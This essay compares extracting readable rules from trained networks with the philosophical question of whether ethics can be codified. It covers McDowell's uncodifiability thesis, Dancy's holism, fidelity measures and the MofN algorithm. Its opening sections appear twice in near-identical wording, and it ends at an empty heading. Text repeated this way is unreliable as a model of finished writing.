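# Extracting Readable Rules from Trained Networks, and What the Loss of Fidelity Says about Codifying Ethics

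## Codes of ethics, uncodifiability and trained networks

Rule extraction methods turn a trained neural network into rules that a person can read. A neural network learns a task from examples and stores the result as a long list of numbers that a person can make almost no sense of. A bank that trains a network to accept or refuse loans may therefore want a page of rules that gives the same answers. The rules usually agree with the network on most cases, but disagreements tend to increase as the rules get shorter. The *fidelity* of the rules is the share of cases on which they agree with the network.

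Moral philosophy has an older, similar dispute. Some philosophers hold that good moral judgment follows a code, a finite set of stated rules that settles cases without further judgment. Others, in a tradition going back to Aristotle, hold that no such set could capture what a person of good judgment knows. The two subjects meet when a researcher trains a network on moral judgments and then tries to extract rules from it. If the rules don't fully reproduce the network's judgments, the code may have been too long or too well hidden for the method to recover, or there may have been no code.

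### The uncodifiability thesis

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) argues for the second view. He starts from the Socratic idea that virtue is a kind of knowledge: a kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, and acts for that reason. If someone could write this knowledge down, each right decision would be the conclusion of a "practical syllogism", an argument with a general principle as its major premise and a fact about the situation as its minor premise. For example, one ought to comfort friends in trouble; this friend is in trouble; so one ought to comfort her.

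The reconstruction works only if there are principles fit for the first line, and McDowell finds it quite implausible that any reasonably adult moral outlook supplies them. He follows Aristotle, for whom the best generalizations about conduct hold only for the most part. However subtle the code, there would be cases in which applying it mechanically struck its own author as wrong. This could happen even if she had not changed her mind, because no universal formula could capture her view. This is the uncodifiability thesis, and it is still discussed in applied ethics. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (Furlan, 2024) examines its consequences for principlism, the approach to medical ethics that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress built on general but defeasible principles. The thesis is about rules that someone applies mechanically, so it does not rule out proverbs,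 advice or rules of thumb.

This argument is mostly an appeal to experience, and McDowell spends more effort on why people resist it. They assume that judging consistently means following a principle one could in theory formulate. McDowell responds with an example from Wittgenstein. A pupil told to "add 2" writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on correctly up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008, and cannot see that he has done anything different. Everything he wrote and said before 1000 was compatible with either continuation. We like to picture a grasp of the rule as a mechanism inside him that makes him continue correctly, but no finite stretch of behaviour could show that the mechanism was there. McDowell thinks we are still right to be confident that other people will add correctly. Our confidence rests on shared human responses, including a shared sense of what is similar to what, and the imagined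 mechanism adds nothing to it.

The argument about "add 2" gives the uncodifiability thesis only limited support. If even arithmetic depends on shared responses, then the lack of a formula in ethics is no sign that moral judgments are arbitrary. But the number series does have a formula, and one could accept the argument while believing that morality has one too. The thesis therefore still depends on the claim that counterexamples to any code will keep turning up. That claim is at least partly empirical, and a trained network might supply evidence about it.

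McDowell replaces the code with a way of seeing situations. Suppose someone misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend in trouble. Several facts about the evening could have moved her, and her conception of how to live shows in which one she sees as salient. If the uncodifiability thesis is right, nobody can explain her choice with a ranking of concerns drawn up in advance for every situation. McDowell adds that the salient reason *silences* the others. When a situation calls for courage, the danger is no reason at all for a courageous person to run away, though it would be a good reason in other circumstances.

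### Holism of reasons

Jonathan Dancy, the most radical of the self-described particularists, centred his case on a related idea, the holism of reasons. Particularists deny that moral judgment depends on moral principles, and generalists affirm it. Holism is the view that a fact that is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason on the opposite side.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates holism about reasons with a funny remark. That the remark would be funny may be a reason for making it, a reason against making it, or neither. If the remark is also offensive, its humour may no longer count at all, in which case the offensiveness is a *defeater*. An audience that will appreciate the joke is an *enabler*, a background condition that lets the humour count as a reason. A needlessly sombre mood may make the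 humour count for more. Atomists, by contrast, hold that a reason always counts in the same direction. Holists claim only that any reason *could* behave differently in some other case, so they can allow that a few reasons never in fact vary.

Holists think that reasons outside morality also depend on context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of a person who has taken a drug that makes red things look blue and blue things look red. When something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for this person it is a reason to believe it is blue.

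An absolute principle, such as "every broken promise is wrong", settles the verdict on its own. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, describe someone who condemns a broken promise, approves of it on learning that it saved a life, and condemns it again on learning that it caused many more deaths. These reversals refute the absolute principle but are compatible with a contributory one, by which breaking a promise always counts against an act but other considerations may count for more. Dancy's holism also challenges contributory principles, since on his view a consideration that counts against one act can count in favor of another.

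I think the generalists clearly have the stronger position on the separate question of whether holism shows that there is no code.

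## Codes of ethics, uncodifiability and trained networks

Rule extraction methods turn a trained neural network into rules that a person can read. A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples and stores the result as a long list of numbers, which a person can barely interpret. A bank that trains a network to approve or refuse loans may therefore want a page of rules that give the same answers. The rules usually agree with the network on most cases, but shorter rules tend to disagree with it more often. The *fidelity* of the rules is the share of cases on which they agree with the network.

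Moral philosophy has an older dispute with a similar form. Some philosophers hold that good moral judgment follows a code, meaning a finite set of stated rules that settles cases without further judgment. Others, in a tradition that goes back to Aristotle, hold that no such set could capture what a person of good judgment knows. A researcher can train a network on moral judgments and then try to extract rules from it. If the rules don't fully match the network's judgments, the code may have been too long or too well hidden in the network for the method to recover, or there may have been no code.

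### The uncodifiability thesis

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) argued for the second view. He starts from the Socratic idea that virtue is a form of knowledge, in that a kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness and acts for that reason. If someone could write this knowledge down, each right decision would be the conclusion of a "practical syllogism", an argument with a general principle as its major premise and a fact about the situation as its minor premise. For example, one ought to comfort friends in trouble; this friend is in trouble; so one ought to comfort her.

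The reconstruction works only if there are principles fit for the first line, and McDowell finds it quite implausible that any reasonably adult moral outlook supplies them. He follows Aristotle, for whom the best generalizations about conduct hold only for the most part. However subtle the code, cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically struck its own author as wrong, even if she had not changed her mind, because no universal formula could capture her view. This is the uncodifiability thesis. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (Furlan 2024) examines its consequences for principlism, the approach to medical ethics associated with Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. The thesis is about rules that someone applies mechanically, so it does not count against proverbs, advice or rules of thumb.

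This argument is mostly an appeal to experience, and McDowell spends more effort on why people resist it. They assume that judging consistently means following a principle that could in theory be formulated. McDowell answers with an example from Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to "add 2" writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and continues correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, and cannot see that he has done anything different. Everything he wrote and said before 1000 was compatible with either continuation. We like to picture a grasp of the rule as an inner mechanism that keeps him applying it correctly, but no finite stretch of behaviour could show that the mechanism was there. McDowell still thinks we are right to be confident in other people's arithmetic. This confidence rests on shared human responses, including a shared sense of what is similar to what, and the imagined mechanism adds nothing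 to it.

The rule-following argument gives the uncodifiability thesis only limited support. If even arithmetic depends on shared responses, then the lack of a formula in ethics doesn't show that moral judgments are arbitrary. But the number series does have a formula, so one could accept everything the argument says about "add 2" and still believe that morality has one too. The thesis therefore depends on the claim that counterexamples to any code will keep turning up. That claim is at least partly empirical, and a trained network might supply evidence about it.

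McDowell replaces the code with a way of seeing situations. For example, someone might miss a pleasant party to talk to a friend in trouble. Several facts about the evening could have moved her, and her conception of how to live shows in which one she sees as salient. A fixed ranking of concerns would explain her choice, but if the uncodifiability thesis is right, nobody can draw up in advance a ranking that covers every predicament. McDowell adds that the salient reason *silences* its rivals. In a situation that calls for courage, the danger gives a courageous person no reason at all to run away, though in other circumstances it would be a good one.

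### Holism of reasons

Particularists, unlike generalists, deny that moral judgment depends on moral principles. Jonathan Dancy, the most radical self-described particularist, centred his case on a related idea, the holism of reasons, according to which a fact that is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason on the opposite side.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates holism about reasons with the example of a funny remark. That the remark would be funny may be a reason for making it, a reason against making it, or neither. If the remark is also offensive, its humour may not count at all, and the offensiveness is then a *defeater*. An audience that will appreciate the joke is an *enabler*, a background condition that lets the humour be a reason. A needlessly sombre mood may make the humour count for more.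 Atomists hold instead that a reason keeps its direction wherever it occurs. Holists claim only that any reason *could* behave differently in some other case, so they can allow that a few reasons never in fact vary.

Holists think that reasons outside morality work this way too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of a person who has taken a drug that makes red things look blue and blue things look red. When something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for this person it is a reason to believe it is blue.

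Holism threatens contributory principles as well as absolute ones. An absolute principle, such as that every broken promise is wrong, settles the verdict on its own. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, describe someone who condemns a broken promise, approves of it on learning that it saved a life, and condemns it again on learning that it led to many more deaths. These reversals refute the absolute principle but are compatible with a contributory one, on which breaking a promise always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. Dancy rejects contributory principles too, because he holds that the same feature can count against one act and in favor of another.

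Holism is compatible with a code of ethics, because reasons, defeaters and enablers might vary in a regular way. For example, "Humour counts in favour of a remark if the audience will appreciate it and the remark is not offensive" is one short rule about a variable reason. Kant arguably thought that happiness counts in favour of an act only when the pursuit of it is consistent with his supreme principle, the categorical imperative. Dancy replies that if holism is true, any such principles would be "cosmic accidents". Generalists answer that this depends on what goodness is, which holism leaves open. This dispute hardly matters to whether ethics can be codified, because an accidental code would still be a code. A network in which one feature's effect flips from case to case therefore models holism but is not evidence that ethics is uncodifiable.

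### Standards, guides and supervenience functions

A moral principle can serve as a *standard*, which explains why acts are right or wrong, or as a *guide*, which helps someone decide what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with investment. "Buy low and sell high" explains what success on the stock market consists in but is useless as advice, while "have a diversified portfolio" is decent advice but explains little. Utilitarians usually treat the principle of utility as a standard and leave daily decisions to common-sense maxims. Kant seems to have wanted the categorical imperative to be both. The distinction matters for extracted rules because a list that someone can follow may not explain why the verdicts are right, and a true explanation may not help someone who has to decide quickly.

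Another kind of general truth about morality does neither job. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that the moral *supervenes* on the non-moral: two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. It follows that a complete table must exist, with a full non-moral description of a situation on each line and the moral verdict beside it. Philosophers call such a table a supervenience function. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* presents it as a series of conditionals: whatever has the natural properties N1 has the moral properties M1, whatever has N2 has M2, and so on. Joining all the descriptions that go with rightness with "or" gives a single exceptionless statement of the form "whatever is N is right".

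Neither side accepts the table of descriptions and verdicts as a victory for generalism, though it looks like one. The statement it yields is massively disjunctive, an endless "this or this or this". Each description includes much that is irrelevant to the verdict, so the line for a lie told at a funeral would include the colour of the mourners' shoes. The table also explains nothing, because finding an act in it shows that the act is wrong but not what makes it wrong. To get from the table to a principle, Jackson, Pettit and Smith need the further claim that the descriptions share some pattern. They support this claim with an argument about how anyone could learn moral words, and Dancy disputes the claim partly by pointing to neural networks.

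### What a trained network is

A network takes in numbers that describe a case and gives out a number or a few numbers as its answer. In between are simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed curve, so that its output is

f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's the weights, b a constant and f the curve. The outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next. The curve is essential. Without it the layers would collapse into one weighted sum, in which a feature with a positive weight always pushes the answer up, and the network would be an atomist about reasons. With it, a feature can push one way in one case and the other way in another.

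A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights. It compares the network's answer on each example with the answer its makers want, then shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. A network that assigns labels to cases is called a *classifier*. One that picks an action for each situation, such as how far to turn the steering wheel given a car's position and speed, is called a *policy*.

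In a 2013 paper in *Topoi*, the philosopher Guarini described a very small classifier of moral cases. Its inputs are phrases about two people, Jack and Jill, one of whom kills the other or allows the other to die, from some motive or with some consequence. The network has 8 input units, 24 hidden units, 24 context units and one output unit. The context units keep a copy of the previous step so that the network can process a case one phrase at a time. Training pushes the output towards 1 for permissible acts and −1 for impermissible ones. If every context unit connects to every hidden unit, as is usual in this design, the network has 8 × 24 + 24 × 24 + 24 = 792 weights, not counting bias terms.

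Those 792 numbers, together with the curve, are already a finite formula. Anyone could use them to work out a verdict by hand on any case the network can take, without using moral judgment. The weights are therefore a code by the letter of the definition. But they resemble a supervenience function, because they map descriptions to verdicts without any reasons in between, and no single weight need stand for anything like cruelty or self-defence. Guarini points out that a network does run on rules, such as the equation for its units, but that these are not substantive moral rules.

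A trained network resembles a supervenience function only in part. The function is correct by definition and covers every natural fact, whereas the network reproduces the verdicts of whoever labelled its examples, covers only the facts its makers chose to encode, and may go wrong on new cases. The network's formula is also far shorter than a table of verdicts. Thirty yes-or-no features allow 2³⁰ combinations, so a table would need more than a billion lines, while a network might cover them with a few thousand weights.

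None of this counts against McDowell. He rejects the psychological mechanism that supposedly guarantees correct rule-following, but he allows that a scientist might predict what someone will write next from a physiological mechanism. His thesis is compatible with finite machinery behind moral judgment, and with a network that matched a wise person's verdicts one by one. The machinery would count against him only if someone could derive genuine rules from it.

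### Opaque and absent codification

Guarini calls a claim or a list of conditions *surveyable* if it can serve as a premise in someone's practical reasoning, and unsurveyable if it is too long for that. His earlier paper, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, gives a similar definition, a standard "with restricted length and complexity". Neither definition sets an exact limit, which surely depends on the reasoner and the time available, but extreme cases are clear. Suppose that killing counts against an act except under any of forty thousand listed conditions. The list could be complete and accurate, and Guarini would allow that it states a true principle, but nobody could reason from it.

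This is one form of *opaque codification*, in which a code exists and reproduces the judgments but is hidden, or too long for people to read and use. McDowell describes the other form in discussing disputes that argument fails to settle, where one party is reduced to saying "But don't you see?" McDowell's opponent supposes that this person has a universal formula but cannot articulate it yet. McDowell thinks only a prejudice about rationality makes it seem that there must be such a formula.

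*Absent codification* is the stronger possibility that no finite set of rules, in the terms at issue, settles all the cases, so there is nothing to extract. One can hold this without giving up principles. On Richard Holton's "principled particularism", every moral truth is explained by some principle, but no finite set of principles explains them all. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) offers a limited defence of the idea that the acts to which a moral word applies have no natural feature in common. Some particularists who reject any rule leading from natural facts to verdicts still accept that an act's being just always counts in its favour, so a code might exist in moral terms even if none exists in natural terms.

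Guarini also considers a mixed case, in which mathematical analysis of a network reveals strong tendencies, such as killing nearly always counting towards "impermissible", but no surveyable list in ordinary language could cover the exceptions. He places this case somewhere between generalism and particularism, and does not claim to have evidence that morality is actually like this.

Even when extracted rules fall short of a network, some finite specification of it always exists. Its weights are one, and if its inputs are a fixed set of yes-or-no features, the full table of its answers is another. There may still be no shorter rules that pick out what matters morally. The existence of a finite specification for the network also does not settle whether the human judgments behind the training examples can be codified. Those judgments may depend on features that no fixed list contains, and a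 network with thirty inputs cannot rule that out.

The two possibilities predict different results as the list of rules gets longer. If the code is opaque, agreement should reach 100 per cent at some finite length and stay there when new kinds of case are added, even if the list is unreadable. If there is no code, each longer list should still have new exceptions as the range of cases widens. A single result, such as a list of ten rules that agrees with its network on 85 per cent of cases, is consistent with both possibilities. It is also consistent with a third, that ten good rules exist but the extraction method failed to find them.

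## How fidelity and simplicity are measured

A claim that ten rules agree with their network on 85 per cent of cases depends on which cases the researcher tested and how they counted the rules. Different choices could change either figure even if the rules and the network stayed the same.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Let f be the network, g the surrogate (the simpler model that imitates it) and D a distribution over cases, which assigns each case a probability of coming up. The fidelity of g is

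fidelity(g) = Pr[g(x) = f(x)], where the case x comes from D.

Accuracy compares the surrogate with the correct answers instead. If h(x) is the answer that the data record as correct for case x, then

accuracy(g) = Pr[g(x) = h(x)].

In ethics, h is usually the verdict of some group of people, so an accurate surrogate is one that agrees with them.

Researchers rarely know D exactly, so they estimate both probabilities by counting agreements on a sample. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, used real cases that had not been used to build the surrogate. Agreement on the cases used to build it would probably be too high, and invented cases might be more or less common in the sample than in the world.

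### Size and the fidelity–complexity curve

Simplicity is harder to define, and most researchers just count parts. In a decision tree, a flowchart of questions with a verdict at the end of each branch, they count the questions or the end points, called leaves. In a set of rules, they count the rules or the conditions in them, such as "it saves a life". *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) lists other measures, including how many different features the rules mention, how long the longest rule is and how much the rules overlap.

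These counts can conflict. Craven trained networks to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. Craven's extraction method, TREPAN, derived trees from these networks that had 11.7 questions on average, compared with 13.2 for trees that another algorithm learned directly from the data. But a single question could cover several features, for example by asking whether at least three of five were present. When Craven counted every feature that the questions mentioned, TREPAN's trees had 105.5 and the other trees had 41.3.

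Description length avoids some of this arbitrariness by counting the bits needed to write the rules in a fixed notation. Four yes-or-no features give eight possible conditions, since each feature can be present or absent, so naming one takes three bits. A rule with four conditions takes 12 bits, plus a few for the "ands" and "ors". A full table of verdicts takes 16 bits, one for each combination of features, so the rule saves very little. With thirty features, a condition takes about six bits, so a four-condition rule is tiny compared with the full table. The result still depends on the notation, because rules about betrayal are shorter in a notation with a short symbol for "betrayal".

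Once there is a measure of size, the *fidelity–complexity curve* gives the best fidelity available at each size:

F(k) = the highest fidelity(g) among all surrogates g of size k or less.

The curve never goes down, because every surrogate allowed at size k is also allowed at size k + 1. Finding F(k) exactly means searching all the surrogates allowed at size k, which is feasible only for small problems. Published curves usually show the fidelity of the best rules an algorithm found, so the true curve may be higher.

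### A worked example

Suppose a network judges acts by four yes-or-no features: the act includes a lie (L), it is part of a game (G), it saves a life (S), and the speaker promised to tell the truth (P). Its verdict is "wrong" exactly when

L and not G and (not S or P).

In words, a lie outside a game is wrong, unless it saves a life and the speaker had made no promise. The four features give 16 possible cases, which we can treat as equally likely. The network classifies only three as wrong.

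The rule "nothing is wrong" has no conditions, and it agrees with the network on 13 of the 16 cases, or 81.25 per cent. The rule "lying is wrong" has one condition. Every act that the network condemns is a lie, but the network permits five of the eight lies, so this rule agrees on only 11 cases, or 68.75 per cent. No other rule with one condition does better. "Everything outside a game is wrong" also makes five mistakes, and the remaining six make at least seven each.

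| Conditions allowed | A best rule | Fidelity over 16 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing is wrong | 81.25% |
| 1 | Nothing is wrong | 81.25% |
| 2 | A lie outside a game is wrong | 93.75% |
| 3 | A lie outside a game is wrong | 93.75% |
| 4 | A lie outside a game is wrong, unless it saves a life and the speaker made no promise | 100% |

Adding a third condition does not make the rule more accurate. The network's verdict depends on all four features, so any rule that leaves one out gets at least one case wrong, and the two-condition rule already gets only one wrong.

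The table assumes that a rule may contain an "unless". If the format allows only separate rules that each end in "wrong", matching the network takes two rules: a lie outside a game that doesn't save a life is wrong, and a lie outside a game that breaks a promise is wrong. Together they have six conditions, and the curve stays at 93.75 per cent until the sixth condition is added. A curve therefore depends on the rule format as well as the network.

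### Rare verdicts and the choice of cases

The empty rule does well in this example only because the network rarely condemns anything, and the rule would do even better if condemnations were rarer. If one act in ten included a lie and the other features stayed equally likely, the network would condemn 3.75 per cent of acts, and "nothing is wrong" would have a fidelity of 96.25 per cent. So a fidelity figure is hard to interpret without the empty rule's score for comparison.

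Another remedy is to measure agreement separately for each verdict and average the results. Over the original 16 cases, "nothing is wrong" matches all 13 permissions and none of the three condemnations, which averages to 50 per cent. "Lying is wrong" matches all three condemnations and eight of the permissions, which averages to about 81 per cent, so the ranking of the two rules reverses. Which measure is better depends on whether it is worse to miss a wrong act or to condemn a permissible one.

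Fidelity depends just as much on the set of cases. Suppose we test the rules only on the eight cases that include a lie. The empty rule's fidelity falls from 81.25 to 62.5 per cent, and a single condition, "wrong unless it is part of a game", now gives 87.5 per cent. Both rules make the same mistakes as before: the empty rule misses three wrong acts, and the rule about games condemns one permissible lie. But there are now half as many cases, and the eight we dropped were easy. A researcher could push the fidelity of almost any sensible rules close to 100 per cent by adding enough easy cases. Ethics has no agreed population of cases to sample from, so a test on everyday conduct would probably give a much higher figure than a test on the dilemmas that philosophers discuss.

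The choice is harder still for policies, because each action affects which situation comes next. Bewley, in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, points out that one could measure fidelity on the situations the network reaches, on those the surrogate reaches when it is in control, or on a few situations of special interest, and that the results will generally differ. In Bewley's simulated driving example, the largest decision trees matched the original policy on more than 99.9 per cent of test cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

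An average can also hide where the disagreements lie. Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022), in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, therefore estimated fidelity separately for each leaf of a tree. Using cases kept out of training, they gave each leaf a range of probabilities that the network would give the same answer there. In one test, they trained a network with 91,456 adjustable numbers on 12,665 molecules to predict which ones block an enzyme involved in human metabolism. Some leaves of the extracted tree almost certainly matched the network, while others matched it poorly or had uncertain fidelity. A moral surrogate could likewise be reliable about promises and unreliable about killing, and a single percentage would not show this.

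Fidelity also gives every disagreement the same weight. Craven extracted trees from a network that predicted daily changes in the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. The trees predicted only whether the rate would go up or down. Their fidelity reached about 80 per cent with the first question and hardly improved as Craven added more. Yet trading on the final tree's predictions over the 216 test days would have produced profits and losses very close to the network's. Craven's explanation was that the tree had trouble mainly with the network's many predictions close to zero and followed the large ones well. In ethics, a disagreement about a borderline white lie would lower fidelity as much as a disagreement about murder.

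### Explaining a network or replacing it

For years researchers tried to make extracted rules both faithful and accurate. In 1995, Andrews and colleagues proposed a framework that included both criteria, along with comprehensibility and consistency. Consistency means that rules extracted after different training runs should classify cases the same way. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, argued that fidelity and accuracy can be incompatible.

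Zhou's argument holds if the network gets even one case wrong. Rules that copy the network on that case lose accuracy, and rules that give the correct answer lose fidelity. In the lying example, suppose the people who supplied the training verdicts believe that a lie that saves a life is never wrong, even if it breaks a promise. The network has learned their view except in one case: when a lie told outside a game saves a life but breaks a promise, the network condemns it. The rule "a lie outside a game is wrong unless it saves a life" then has an accuracy of 100 per cent and a fidelity of 93.75 per cent. The four-condition rule that copies the network has an accuracy of 93.75 per cent and a fidelity of 100 per cent, and no rule can reach 100 per cent on both.

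Zhou concluded that researchers had confused two goals. Someone who wants to understand a network needs rules that reproduce its mistakes, and should ignore accuracy. Zhou calls this rule extraction *for* neural networks. Someone who wants a readable model to replace the network should ignore fidelity, because the network was only a tool for finding good rules. Zhou calls this rule extraction *using* neural networks. Several researchers had found that their extracted rules were more accurate on new cases than the original network. That helps anyone replacing the network, but it makes the rules a worse explanation because they no longer show how the network behaves.

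This seems right for judging the finished rules, though fidelity can still help in producing them. Johansson and colleagues note that trees trained on a network's answers are often more accurate than trees trained directly on the data, possibly because the network smooths out irregularities in the examples. A researcher can therefore train the rules to imitate the network and then judge them by accuracy alone.

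The distinction between fidelity and accuracy also applies to networks that make moral judgments. Someone who wants to know whether a network's judgments follow a code needs rules with high fidelity, while a code that people could live by should be accurate when measured against judgments worth following. We might learn something about those human judgments from rules that corrected the network's mistakes, but such rules would misdescribe the network.

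### Which rules people can follow

Experiments with human readers give some idea of how long a code can be and still be surveyable in Guarini's sense, meaning that a person can use it as a premise in reasoning.

The most careful of these studies, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), recruited 900 people online and gave them short sets of rules that linked an alien's circumstances to the food it liked, or its symptoms to the drugs it needed. Because the rules were about aliens, nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or work out whether changing one fact would affect whether a recommendation was right. The researchers dropped everyone who failed the practice questions and a few people who took too long, which left 367.

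Longer rule sets slowed people down a little. The sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and each extra line added about one second to the time taken for a correct answer, though this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Each new concept, such as a combination of symptoms that the rules treated as a unit, added about six seconds. Naming a concept and defining it on a separate line, instead of spelling it out wherever it was needed, slowed people by about 8 seconds in the food setting and 13 in the drug setting. Repeating a condition in several lines made no significant difference. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (2018) had also found that extra lines and new concepts slowed people down much more than repetition did.

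None of these changes significantly affected how often people were right. That may be because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed and had already excluded those who struggled. Ten lines may also be too few to cause more mistakes. Lage and colleagues cite an experiment on house prices by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which people predicted the output of longer models less accurately. In the experiment on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to work out the effect of a changed fact than to predict a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. Moral reasoning often involves questions about changed facts, such as whether a lie would still have been wrong if the speaker had promised nothing.

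Moral rules might be easier to follow than rules about aliens, since readers would not have to look up a word like "betrayal". They might also be harder, because readers may apply their own opinions about the right answer instead of the rule.

Studies with rules from real networks are smaller. *RuleMatrix* (2018) gave nine people an interactive display of 20 rules, each with one to three conditions, extracted from a network that predicted diabetes. They took an average of 14 minutes 43 seconds to complete 12 tasks, a little over a minute each, but needed extra time to compare several rules and features. One participant had trouble understanding that all the conditions in a rule must be true at the same time. In *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022), domain experts looked at no more than two features at once. *Visualizing Rule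 Sets* suggests that lists of more than about ten rules can become surprisingly daunting. These rough figures suggest that a surveyable code would have to be very short, or organised so that a reader needs only a small part of it at a time.

The best format seems to depend on the task. Lage and colleagues report that *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans et al., 2011) found that people were more accurate with decision tables in a credit-scoring task. Other researchers found that trees worked better than tables for following investment strategies, and that structured if-then text worked better than either for finding the conditions that led to a given action.

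People can follow a rule without believing it. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, call a model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. They showed people pairs of machine-learned rules about poisonous mushrooms, traffic deaths, film ratings and the quality of life in cities, and asked which rule in each pair was more plausible. The two rules covered similar numbers of cases but usually differed in length. Across their experiments they collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people. They found no general preference for shorter rules, and in two of the four subjects people preferred the longer ones.

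The content of a rule also affects whether people find it plausible. In earlier work by Paulheim, people found it plausible that a city has a high quality of life if it has hosted the Summer Olympics. They were much less convinced by a rule that required at least one record made in the city and at least 22 companies or organisations, though it is just as easy to apply. A short moral code could fail in the same way if people were able to follow every rule but saw no reason to accept them.

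## Reading rules off a network's weights

Weight-based extraction, which the literature calls *decompositional*, translates a network's units into rules one at a time. It determines which inputs activate each unit, then combines the resulting rules from the first layer to the last. The alternative, query-based extraction, derives rules from the network's outputs without using its weights.

The translation is easiest if every unit is nearly always fully on or fully off, with an output close to 1 or close to 0. A unit then behaves like a switch that turns on when its weighted sum exceeds a threshold θ:

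w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ.

The threshold θ is the constant b from the earlier formula with its sign reversed. If the inputs are also 0 or 1, each one adds either its full weight or nothing, so finding the unit's rules means finding which sets of weights add up to more than θ.

### Searching for sufficient sets

A unit that stands for "this act is wrong" might have four yes-or-no inputs: the act harms someone, includes a lie, breaks a promise, and benefits only the person doing it. Their weights are 3.1, 2.9, 3.0 and 3.0, and the threshold is 8. A search starts with single inputs, and none reaches 8. No pair does either, since the heaviest adds up to only 6.1. Every set of three exceeds 8, since the lightest adds up to 8.9. The set of all four exceeds it too, but that rule is redundant. So the search returns four rules, such as "an act that harms someone, includes a lie and breaks a promise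 is wrong", with twelve conditions in all.

Saito and Nakano used a method of this kind for medical diagnosis in 1988. In *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets*, Fu (1991) presented an algorithm that also finds rules that count against a conclusion, and tested it on detecting wind shear with infrared sensors. The sign of a weight helps the search a little, because an input with a negative weight can only make the unit less likely to switch on, so it can appear in a rule only as something that must be absent.

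Search time grows exponentially with the number of inputs, because n inputs have 2ⁿ possible sets. Four inputs have 16, and thirty have more than a billion. Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule, which for thirty inputs would cut the number of sets to 31,930. But a unit that needs five inputs to switch on would then yield no rules. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) reports that even with this limit, Saito and Nakano extracted more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 outputs.

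A faster search would not solve this second problem. If a unit has thirty equally weighted inputs and turns on when any fifteen of them are active, writing a separate rule for each set of fifteen takes 155,117,520 rules. In English the same condition is "at least fifteen of these thirty", so the list is long only because of its format.

### The MofN algorithm

Towell and Shavlik noticed that the lists from subset search often had this hidden structure, and they designed the MofN algorithm to look for it directly. An M-of-N rule holds when at least M of its N conditions are true. It is an ordinary "and" when M equals N, and an "or" when M is 1.

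Towell and Shavlik applied MofN to networks built by their system, KBANN, rather than to ordinary networks. KBANN starts from rules that experts have already written. It creates a unit for each conclusion in those rules, gives heavy weights to the links that the rules require and light weights to the others, and then trains the network on examples. The units therefore have names from the start, and the extracted rules can reuse them. This assumes that training leaves each unit's meaning roughly unchanged, which Towell and Shavlik found was usually true of their networks.

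To see how the algorithm works, suppose that the unit for wrong acts also has five minor inputs with weights of about 0.3.

1. The algorithm groups links with similar weights. It keeps merging the two closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other. The four strong links form one group and the five weak links another.
2. It replaces each weight with the average of its group, here 3.0 and 0.3.
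3. It removes groups that cannot affect the result. With two strong inputs the sum is 6, and all five weak inputs raise it only to 7.5. With three strong inputs it is already 9. The weak group never matters, so it goes. If this arithmetic does not settle the question, the algorithm tries removing the group on each training example, and drops it if the unit never changes state.
4. It freezes the remaining weights and retrains the thresholds, because the earlier steps may have changed when units switch on.
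5. It writes each unit as a weighted rule. In the example, an act is wrong if 3.0 times the number of strong features present is more than 8.
6. It removes the weights where it can. Here the rule becomes "an act is wrong if at least three of these four features are present".

The last step, removing the weights, can produce several rules. In an example from Towell and Shavlik, each true condition in a group of four adds 5.1, each true condition in a group of three adds 3.5, and the total must exceed 10. This becomes three rules: two conditions from the first group, one from the first and two from the second, or all three from the second. If removing the weights would take more than five rules, the algorithm keeps them.

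The third step can reduce fidelity. Suppose the unit had ten weak inputs instead of five. Together they could add 3.0, so an act with two strong features and at least seven weak ones would switch the unit on. If no training example had this combination, the algorithm would drop the weak group, and the extracted rule would permit acts that the network condemns. Towell and Shavlik attribute most errors in extracted rules to the cumulative effect of weak links that the rules leave out. Rules extracted from a moral network might lose fidelity in the same way when many minor considerations together change the verdict.

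### The DNA experiments

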